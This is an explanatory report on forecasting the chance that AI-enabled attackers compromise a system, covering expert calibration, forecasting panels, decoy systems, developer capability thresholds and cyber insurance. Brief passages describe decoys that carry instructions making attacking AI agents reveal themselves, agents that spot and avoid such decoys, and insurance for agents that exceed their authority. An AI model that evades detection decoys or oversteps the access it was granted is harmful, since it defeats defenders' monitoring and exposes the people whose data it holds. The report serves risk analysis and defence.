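When there are no data, forecasters ask experts, and a cyber defence exercise that Holm and colleagues studied allowed a rare direct check of such estimates. Before the exercise, 15 participants estimated the chance that an attack would let the attacker run code on a machine remotely. A model built from their answers gave 80.5% for the kind of system that the researchers could observe. The attackers succeeded in 56 of 169 attempts, or 33.1%. Individual estimates for that kind of system ranged from 50% to 99%, so all of them were too high.

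Part of the gap may come from the meaning of "attack". The researchers counted each burst of activity against one service as an attempt. An expert who had in mind a whole series of tries would have been right to give a high figure, because the attackers compromised all seven systems at least once. The 80.5% is also for an attacker who is a legitimate user of the service, which the researchers couldn't confirm. For an attacker without that access, the experts' model gives 52%, still well above the observed rate. The researchers could check only one of the questionnaire's eight scenarios, so the exercise is weak evidence of how accurate experts are in general.

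It is hard to tell in advance which experts to trust. *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance* (2014) compared calibration with other qualities in four cyber security surveys of 271 people. Neither experience nor self-declared expertise correlated significantly with calibration. Agreement with the other experts did correlate significantly, but the average correlation of 0.41 explains only about a sixth of the variation. Experts can also agree and all be wrong. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) acknowledges this limitation in the expert panel that the non-profit SaferAI ran to estimate the effect of AI on attacks.

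Cooke's classical model, a method for combining experts' judgements, tests the experts first. The analyst asks them "seed" questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. In *Assessing Supply Chain Cyber Risks* (2019), one was the number of new ransomware types over the last year. Each expert gives a median and a range that should contain the answer 90% of the time, so a calibrated expert's answers should fall below the range 5% of the time, in its lower and upper parts 45% each, and above it 5%. If $s_i$ is the share that actually falls in each part and $p_i$ the share that should, the method computes

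$$2N\sum_i s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

for $N$ questions. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, using a chi-squared approximation. Multiplying it by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are gives the expert's weight.

Suppose two experts each answer ten seed questions. For the first expert, one true answer falls below the stated range, eight fall inside it (four on each side of the median) and one falls above, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert is overconfident, with three true answers below the range, four inside (two on each side of the median) and three above, and scores 0.0018. The second expert will have almost no influence on the result unless their ranges are enormously more informative.

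Cooke and Goossens compared this weighting with two alternatives in 45 past studies. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), Cooke's weighting came first in 27 of them and beat equal weights in 44. But Cooke and Goossens judged the results by the same product of calibration and information that sets the weights, which probably favours the method. Another weakness is that the answers to seed questions may depend on each other. For example, the answers to ten questions about ransomware in one year could easily all be high. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this dependence.

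In security, most of the estimates produced with this method have not been checked. *Estimates of success rates of remote arbitrary code execution attacks* (Sommestad, Holm and Ekstedt, 2012) used it to estimate that 15 to 67% of attacks on servers succeed, depending on the scenario. The later range experiment with ready-made exploits found a success rate of 0.65%. The two results are not directly comparable, because a skilled attacker would have adapted the exploits, but the difference shows how precisely an estimate must define "an attack". Good answers about ransomware counts also don't show that an expert can judge the chance of a break-in. *How to Measure Cyber Resilience of an Autonomous Agent* (2021) notes that it is also unclear how long calibration training keeps experts accurate.

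### Forecasting panels and AI forecasters

Public forecasting platforms score everyone's predictions, but their cyber questions are mostly about rare events. *Findings From the White Hat Cyber Forecasting Tournament* (Brooks, Rosenzweig and Beck, 2023) describes 43 questions on the platform Metaculus. Of these, 31 were yes-or-no questions with a clear answer, and 30 of those resolved as "no". On a logarithmic scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1, the average forecaster's median prediction scored 0.43 and Metaculus's weighted prediction scored 0.64. The averages for all Metaculus questions were 0.29 and 0.33, respectively.

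Answering 10% to all 31 questions would have scored about 0.75, higher than either score, so these results are not clear evidence of success in cyber forecasting. The published averages include one further question, which might change the comparison with the weighted prediction. Brooks and colleagues say that the forecasts' quality depends on how hard the questions were. Six of the 43 questions had no clear answer, in several cases because a company had stopped publishing the statistic.

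Two forecasting questions about AI attacks both resolved as "no". Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) asked whether one would occur before 2025, and its 132 forecasters gave a probability of 0.4%. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) asked about an attack on a G20 country's critical infrastructure before July 2026, and its 67 forecasters ended at 4%. If the true probabilities had been three times as high as these forecasts, there would still have been an 87% chance that both questions resolved as "no". The RAND question also required public reports that described the attack as using AI and attributed it to a state, so an attack that nobody had traced by the deadline would have counted as no attack.

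Forecasts of what AI systems can do are easier to check. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey of 421 people, many of them early in AI careers. They expected the best score on Cybench, a set of hacking competition tasks, to rise from 35% to 62% during 2025, but it reached 82%. They were much closer on several other benchmarks. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cyber risk from low to medium, which it did. A forecaster who based the success probability on this panel's Cybench forecast would have set it too low, but one benchmark in one year doesn't show that panels always underestimate hacking ability.

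Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) contains cyber forecasts that can be checked later. If AI progress is slow, the median expert expects cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 and $46 billion in 2031. If it is rapid, the figures are $31 billion and $70 billion. The forecasts will be hard to score because the scenarios describe AI progress by 2030, so nobody will know for years which 2026 forecast applies. The losses also include fraud, not just break-ins.

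AI systems now make forecasts too, and could cheaply supply estimates for thousands of targets. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave panels of five AI "experts" all but one of the published scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks and asked them to estimate the missing score. Estimates from the two leading models they tested were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. The models' calibration errors, which measure the gap between average estimates and average results among similar predictions, were 1.6 to 4.1 points.

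These results are good for filling gaps in a table of scores but much less impressive for the clinic, because an error of 5 points is ten times a success probability of 0.5%. The AI experts' plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. On one benchmark, miscalibration was largest when the missing agent was better than all the others on the list, which is usually the case when a new model comes out.

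In ForecastBench results from 2024, collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), AI forecasters did about as well as the public on general questions. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, had a Brier score of 0.096 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the public and 0.122 for the best AI system when it could see the crowd's forecast. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, reports in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that they still led in March 2026. But *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) finds that AI forecasting ability depends on the kind of question, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that ForecastBench has not yet targeted technical questions about AI risk. The latter also treats as an open question whether superforecasters can estimate how much a model helps with a particular step of an attack.

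### Checks that are feasible now

The easiest improvement is to register forecasts in advance. Each entry would state the six things a forecast has to specify, the scoring rule, the waiting period and who decides what happened. Registration stops forecasters from publishing only their successes or redefining compromise afterwards. The archive of the RAND Forecasting Initiative shows that this can work at scale, though it has scores for 298 of the 409 questions the programme published. A register of cyber forecasts should avoid questions that can be resolved only if one company keeps releasing a statistic.

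Authorised attacks on real systems would test the success probability directly. Suppose 200 organisations each allow two attempts by the same AI attacker, with a fixed budget and without warning the staff who watch the alerts. The 400 runs would cost about $67,000 in model use, based on GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168 on Zero Energy. Supervising them safely would cost much more. If the correlation between attempts on the same target were 0.5, the 400 runs would give as much information as about 267 independent runs. That is enough to tell a 10% success rate from 5%, which takes about 150 independent runs, but far from enough to tell 2% from 1%. The testers would also have to stop before causing harm, and the organisations that volunteer may not be typical.

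Authorised attacks don't show how often real attackers try. Researchers can measure that with decoys, often called honeypots, which are systems set up only to be attacked. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) recounts that in late 2024 researchers began using decoys containing instructions that make an attacking AI agent reveal itself. Such decoys can help count AI attackers separately from people, which insurance claims can't do. If 500 decoys drew 10 full attacks by AI agents in a year, the attempt rate would be 0.02 per decoy per year, with a plausible range of about 0.01 to 0.04.

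That rate would be too low if agents recognise the decoys and leave. In *Honeyval* (2026), AI agents identified simple rule-based decoys at very high rates, but decoys that used a language model to generate responses mostly fooled them. *Say Shibboleth* also cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect of being decoys. An attacker who wants a particular clinic's records won't go to a decoy, so the count mainly covers attackers who search widely for anything vulnerable.

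Testing each step separately takes fewer runs than testing whole attacks, because each step succeeds more often. The clinic's 0.5% chance per attempt is the product of a 2.5% chance of getting inside and a 20% chance of then reaching the server before being removed. Testing entry with 1,000 attempts from outside, and the remaining step with 100 attempts that start inside, would estimate that product with a typical error of about 28% of its value. Matching that precision with whole attacks would take about 2,500 attempts.

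Multiplying the two averages can still give the wrong answer. Suppose half of all clinics have a 4% chance of letting the attacker in and a 35% chance of then failing to stop the attacker in time, while the other half have chances of 1% and 5%. The averages are again 2.5% and 20%, which multiply to 0.5%, but the average chance of compromise is 0.73% because the clinics that are easiest to enter are also the slowest to respond. Testers would detect this only if they tried both steps at the same clinics.

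## Which decisions can the estimates support?

Most decisions based on these estimates are yes or no. A clinic decides whether to connect its records server to the internet, a developer whether to release a model, and an insurer whether to accept a customer. To decide from a probability, the decision-maker also has to state how much harm a compromise would cause and how much risk is tolerable.

### Choosing between two controls

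Suppose a compromise would cost the clinic $1 million, and the clinic can pay for one of two controls, each costing $10,000 a year. A search for flaws would halve the share of attempts that get inside, and therefore the hazard. A round-the-clock monitoring service would cut the average time to remove an intruder from 5 hours to 1. An attacker who needs 20 hours on average would then succeed before being removed in 4.8% of cases instead of 20%, so the hazard would fall by 76%.

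The expected yearly cost is the price of the control plus the remaining probability of compromise times $1 million.

| Yearly chance without a new control | No new control | Search for flaws | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5% (assumed attempts and success rate) | $95,000 | $59,000 | $34,000 |
| 0.65% (insurance claims) | $6,500 | $13,300 | $11,600 |

Monitoring beats the search in both rows, although the two forecasts differ by a factor of about 15. An error in the attempt rate can't change which control is better, because it multiplies the hazard by the same factor under either one. An error in the attacker's estimated speed could change which is better. If the attacker needs only 2 hours on average, monitoring lowers its chance of winning the race from 71% to 33%, so the hazard falls by 53%, barely more than with the search.

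Whether to buy either control does depend on the absolute probability. Monitoring pays for itself if the yearly chance of compromise without it is above about 1.3%. It would still be worth buying if the forecast of 9.5% were seven times too high, but not if the figure from insurance claims were right.

The clinic can still choose sensibly without knowing which forecast is right. If the true chance is 0.65%, buying monitoring wastes about $5,000 a year. If it is 9.5%, not buying monitoring costs about $62,000 a year. Monitoring is therefore the better choice on average if the clinic gives the higher forecast at least an 8% chance of being right.

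The clinic's board might also set a ceiling, such as 5% a year, because patients would suffer much of the harm and never agreed to the risk. Under the higher forecast, the server's risk would exceed that ceiling with no new control, fall just below it with the search (4.9%) and fall well below it with monitoring (2.4%). The board can't derive the ceiling from data alone, however much it has. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, a report from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call defining intolerable risk a societal challenge, not a statistical one. They add that people exposed to a risk they didn't choose are often badly placed to get the limit changed.

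Some decisions are about how much to connect, such as how much access the clinic gives to an AI agent of its own. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI ($\alpha$) and how much to spend on security ($d$). The firm maximises

$$(\theta+\mu)\alpha-\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta-d,$$

where $\theta$ is the AI's capability, $\mu$ is the firm's readiness to use it and $\lambda$ measures how much a breach costs. The first two terms are the gain in productivity, and the third is the chance of a breach times the damage. If $\lambda\theta$ is above 1, the best security budget makes $\alpha+d$ equal to $\alpha\sqrt{\lambda\theta}$. Substituting this gives the best level of deployment,

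$$\alpha^*=\theta+\mu+1-2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}.$$

With $\lambda=4$ and $\mu=5$, the best level of deployment falls from 3 to 2 as the AI's capability rises from 1 to 4, then returns to 3 when capability reaches 9. A firm may therefore do best to deploy a more capable AI less widely. The result depends on Choi's assumption that firms give more capable systems more access. That assumption need not hold for a clinic that lets its agent see only the records each task needs. Choi has no data on breaches, so we can't tell from the model whether a real clinic is in the range where deployment should fall as capability rises.

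### Thresholds based on what a model can do

A developer deciding whether to release a model has a harder problem than the clinic, because the release affects every target that users might attack. If the release added 0.01 percentage points to the yearly risk of each of a million organisations, no single organisation would notice, but there would be about 100 more compromises a year. Developers mostly avoid estimating such effects and instead set thresholds based on what a model can do.

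OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the best-known example. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches "Critical" if, with tools but no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from only a general goal.

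These definitions include no probability, time window or attempt rate. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objects that AI could greatly strengthen human attackers before automating anything.

In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical capabilities in the then-unreleased Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. Acting when a level can't be ruled out is cautious, like comparing a ceiling with the top of an estimate's range instead of its middle.

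A Critical rating doesn't necessarily prevent release. NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating* reports that OpenAI released the model only to vetted customers for authorised security work. OpenAI said the model had helped develop exploits for 948 flaws in Linux's core software, 588 of them previously unknown. Restricting access should reduce how many attempts criminals make with the model, but the rating can't be used to estimate by how much.

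The definitions may also have changed, since Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that a new version of the framework was in preparation. Constantin also puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A threshold can require such monitoring, but OpenAI would need an estimate of the harm it prevents to judge whether it is worth the extra computing.

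Jackson and colleagues compare several developers' frameworks and object to treating a threshold as a strict yes or no. A model just below the threshold counts as safe and one just above it as risky, and new evidence has no effect until it moves a model across. They also criticise developers for using undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant", and for often comparing a new model with earlier AI systems instead of with attackers who have no AI. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one can pass this comparison while the total risk keeps growing.

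Some AI companies' frameworks contain numbers. Magic's refers to a tenfold reduction in the cost of certain attacks, and Meta's refers to flaws that would take expert teams at least a month to find. An early OpenAI framework proposed a threshold of more than doubling productivity on key hacking tasks, but the company later dropped it. These numbers measure uplift, or how much AI helps an attacker, so a forecaster would still need a base rate and an attempt rate to estimate the probability of compromise.

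European rules leave the choice of method largely to developers. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Those who follow it estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, either as a qualitative rating or as a number. They also define risk tiers by model capabilities, and may add risk estimates to those tiers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* counts cyber offence as a systemic risk when a model could enable large-scale, sophisticated attacks. A developer could therefore satisfy the code without estimating the risk to one clinic.

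### Breaking a threshold into probabilities

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks as an alternative to cut-offs. These are diagrams of variables and their dependencies, which an analyst can use to compute joint probabilities. Their example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. The diagram links variables such as AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email.

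They present the diagram as an illustration, but a small invented calculation shows how such a network would work. Suppose 80% of attackers' messages are convincing because AI writes them. The filter lets through 10% of convincing messages and 2% of crude ones. For the chance that an employee clicks, take two rates that Jackson and colleagues cite from an experiment: 54% for AI-written messages and 12% for traditional ones. The chance that a given message gets a click is

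$$0.8\times0.10\times0.54+0.2\times0.02\times0.12\approx4.4\%.$$

If only 10% of messages were convincing, as might be the case without AI, the result would be 0.8%. An analyst can also use the network to compare defences. Training that lowered the 54% to 40% would reduce the 4.4% to 3.2%. A filter that caught 97.25% of convincing messages, the detection rate that the same experiment found for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would reduce the 4.4% to 1.2%. The analyst can reason backwards from a click, which implies a 99% chance that the message was convincing.

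A click is still well short of administrator control, and most of these inputs are guesses. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for turning test results into probabilities. Security companies, whose reports are an important source of data, may exaggerate threats to attract customers. The network's structure and numbers also need regular revision. One check that Jackson and colleagues propose is whether a network given only earlier data predicts later incidents, but a few famous incidents would be a weak test of a probability.

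People using the network also still need to choose a cut-off. If it gives a 15% chance that the risk is "intolerable", for example, somebody has to decide whether that is enough to delay a release. Jackson and colleagues recognise that developers and regulators still need rules linking the results to actions.

### How insurers treat compromise by AI

Insurers usually price a risk from past claims, but Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* reports relatively little claims history for losses caused by AI. Martin Eling of the University of St. Gallen recommends pricing from scenarios, with low limits and narrowly defined cover, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks*. He considers AI-enabled cyber incidents potentially insurable, but failures that hit many organisations at once much less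 so.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 clinics for $1 million each, and each clinic has a 0.65% yearly chance of compromise. Expected claims are $650,000 a year, and if compromises are independent, the chance of five or more in a year is below 0.1%. Now add a 1% yearly chance that an AI attacker finds a flaw in software that 40 of the clinics share and compromises them all. Expected claims rise only to about $1.05 million a year, but the insurer must be able to pay $40 million at once.

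RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson, examines insurers' filings along with AI incidents, lawsuits and state laws. According to Hinton's account of the findings, *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026), some insurers exclude AI losses and others expressly cover them, but most have policies that do neither. Under these policies, insurers may still pay for AI losses, but disputes are more likely. The insurance start-up AIUC estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI sits in such policies and is "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). Some people in the industry call warnings like this overblown and suspect they are meant to sell new products, which AIUC offers.

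Most of the new AI exclusions apply to insurance other than cyber insurance. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites 2,369 exclusions for generative AI that insurers had filed by mid-2026, all for general liability policies. For cyber policies, Reuters found that insurers were mostly clarifying how existing wording applies to AI, though some were discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations. *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, also finds that exclusions that would affect the victim of an AI attack are not yet widespread. Typical cyber policies cover unauthorised access by a person or a program.

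The clinic's own agent is a harder case because the clinic gave it access. If the agent exposes patient records while doing a job, the clinic may suffer a serious loss but have no unauthorised access to claim for. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that the insurer Cowbell plans to start selling a policy in January 2027 for agents that exceed their authority. A clinic using a forecast to decide how much insurance to buy should therefore check that the forecast and the policy define compromise the same way.

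Testing may eventually make up for some of the missing claims history. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely a system is to make errors. Like tests of AI attackers, these simulations give a rate per run, so the insurer still has to estimate how many runs there will be and how much each error would cost.

### The case for and against using numbers

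Precise figures can make a weak estimate look strong. With the search for flaws, the clinic's yearly chance of compromise is 4.9% if it faces 20 attempts a year and 5.1% if it faces 21. The server therefore meets a 5% ceiling at 20 attempts but not at 21, and nobody knows the attempt rate that accurately. A manager who wants to keep the server online could easily assume 20. Jackson and colleagues argue that giving a distribution instead of a single figure prevents false precision. A distribution helps, but it can also be too narrow, as experts' overconfidence in calibration studies shows.

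Low estimates can also lead people to approve systems one by one without considering the combined risk. Suppose the clinic allows any system with a yearly risk below 1% and connects ten systems at 0.65% each. Every system passes, but if the risks are independent, the chance that at least one is compromised in a year is 6.3%. A limit on the clinic's total risk would prevent this, provided someone keeps the total up to date.

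Verdicts have weaknesses similar to those of estimates, and these weaknesses are harder to see. A developer can stretch the meaning of "significant" just as a manager can adjust an attempt rate. The adjusted rate is easier to check, because anyone can recalculate the estimate with a different one.

Numbers also help people find out why they disagree. Suppose one forecaster gives the clinic 9.5% and another gives 0.65%. They can compare their inputs. If they both think each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, the higher forecast implies 20 attempts a year and the lower one about 1.3. They can then look for evidence of serious attacks in the records of the clinic and similar organisations. Two auditors who had written "secure" and "not secure" would find it much harder to work out what to investigate.

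SaferAI's researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures from their models of AI-assisted attacks. That is sensible for any estimate with inputs this uncertain, but the clinic can follow the advice and still use the numbers. It preferred monitoring to the search even when estimates of the risk differed fifteenfold, whereas one extra attack a year was enough to push the estimated risk above its 5% ceiling.

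### When a rule or a worst-case bound works better

Some decisions don't need a probability estimate. If a flaw on the clinic's server is in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws and a safe patch is available, the clinic should install the patch. A rule to patch all such flaws within a few days is quicker to apply than a forecast and harder for a busy manager to argue with.

A worst-case bound is useful when one input is small and reasonably well known. At the invented rate of 0.0002 attacks a year, the clinic's yearly risk from stray agents would be at most 0.02%, even if every attack succeeded. For criminals who make 20 attempts a year, the bound is nearly 100%, which is useless to the clinic.

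In that case the clinic can instead assume that an attacker will get in, and limit what the attacker could take or destroy. Moving old records offline would reduce the number exposed, and a backup that no network account can reach would let the clinic recover after an attacker wipes the server. If they are cheap enough, both measures are worth having whether the yearly chance is 0.65% or 9.5%.

Bounds and fixed rules are most valuable when a loss would be enormous and irreversible. Suppose releasing a model might lead to an attack that causes $10 billion in damage. The expected loss is $1 million if the chance of the attack is 1 in 10,000, but $10,000 if it is 1 in a million. Existing tests can't distinguish between these two probabilities, so the expected loss is not a sound basis for deciding whether to release the model. A capability threshold with strict limits on access is easier to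 apply, even though the threshold's position is partly arbitrary.

Planning for the worst case can also do harm. If a clinic took its records server offline to rule out attacks from the internet, doctors elsewhere might be unable to check a patient's allergies in an emergency.
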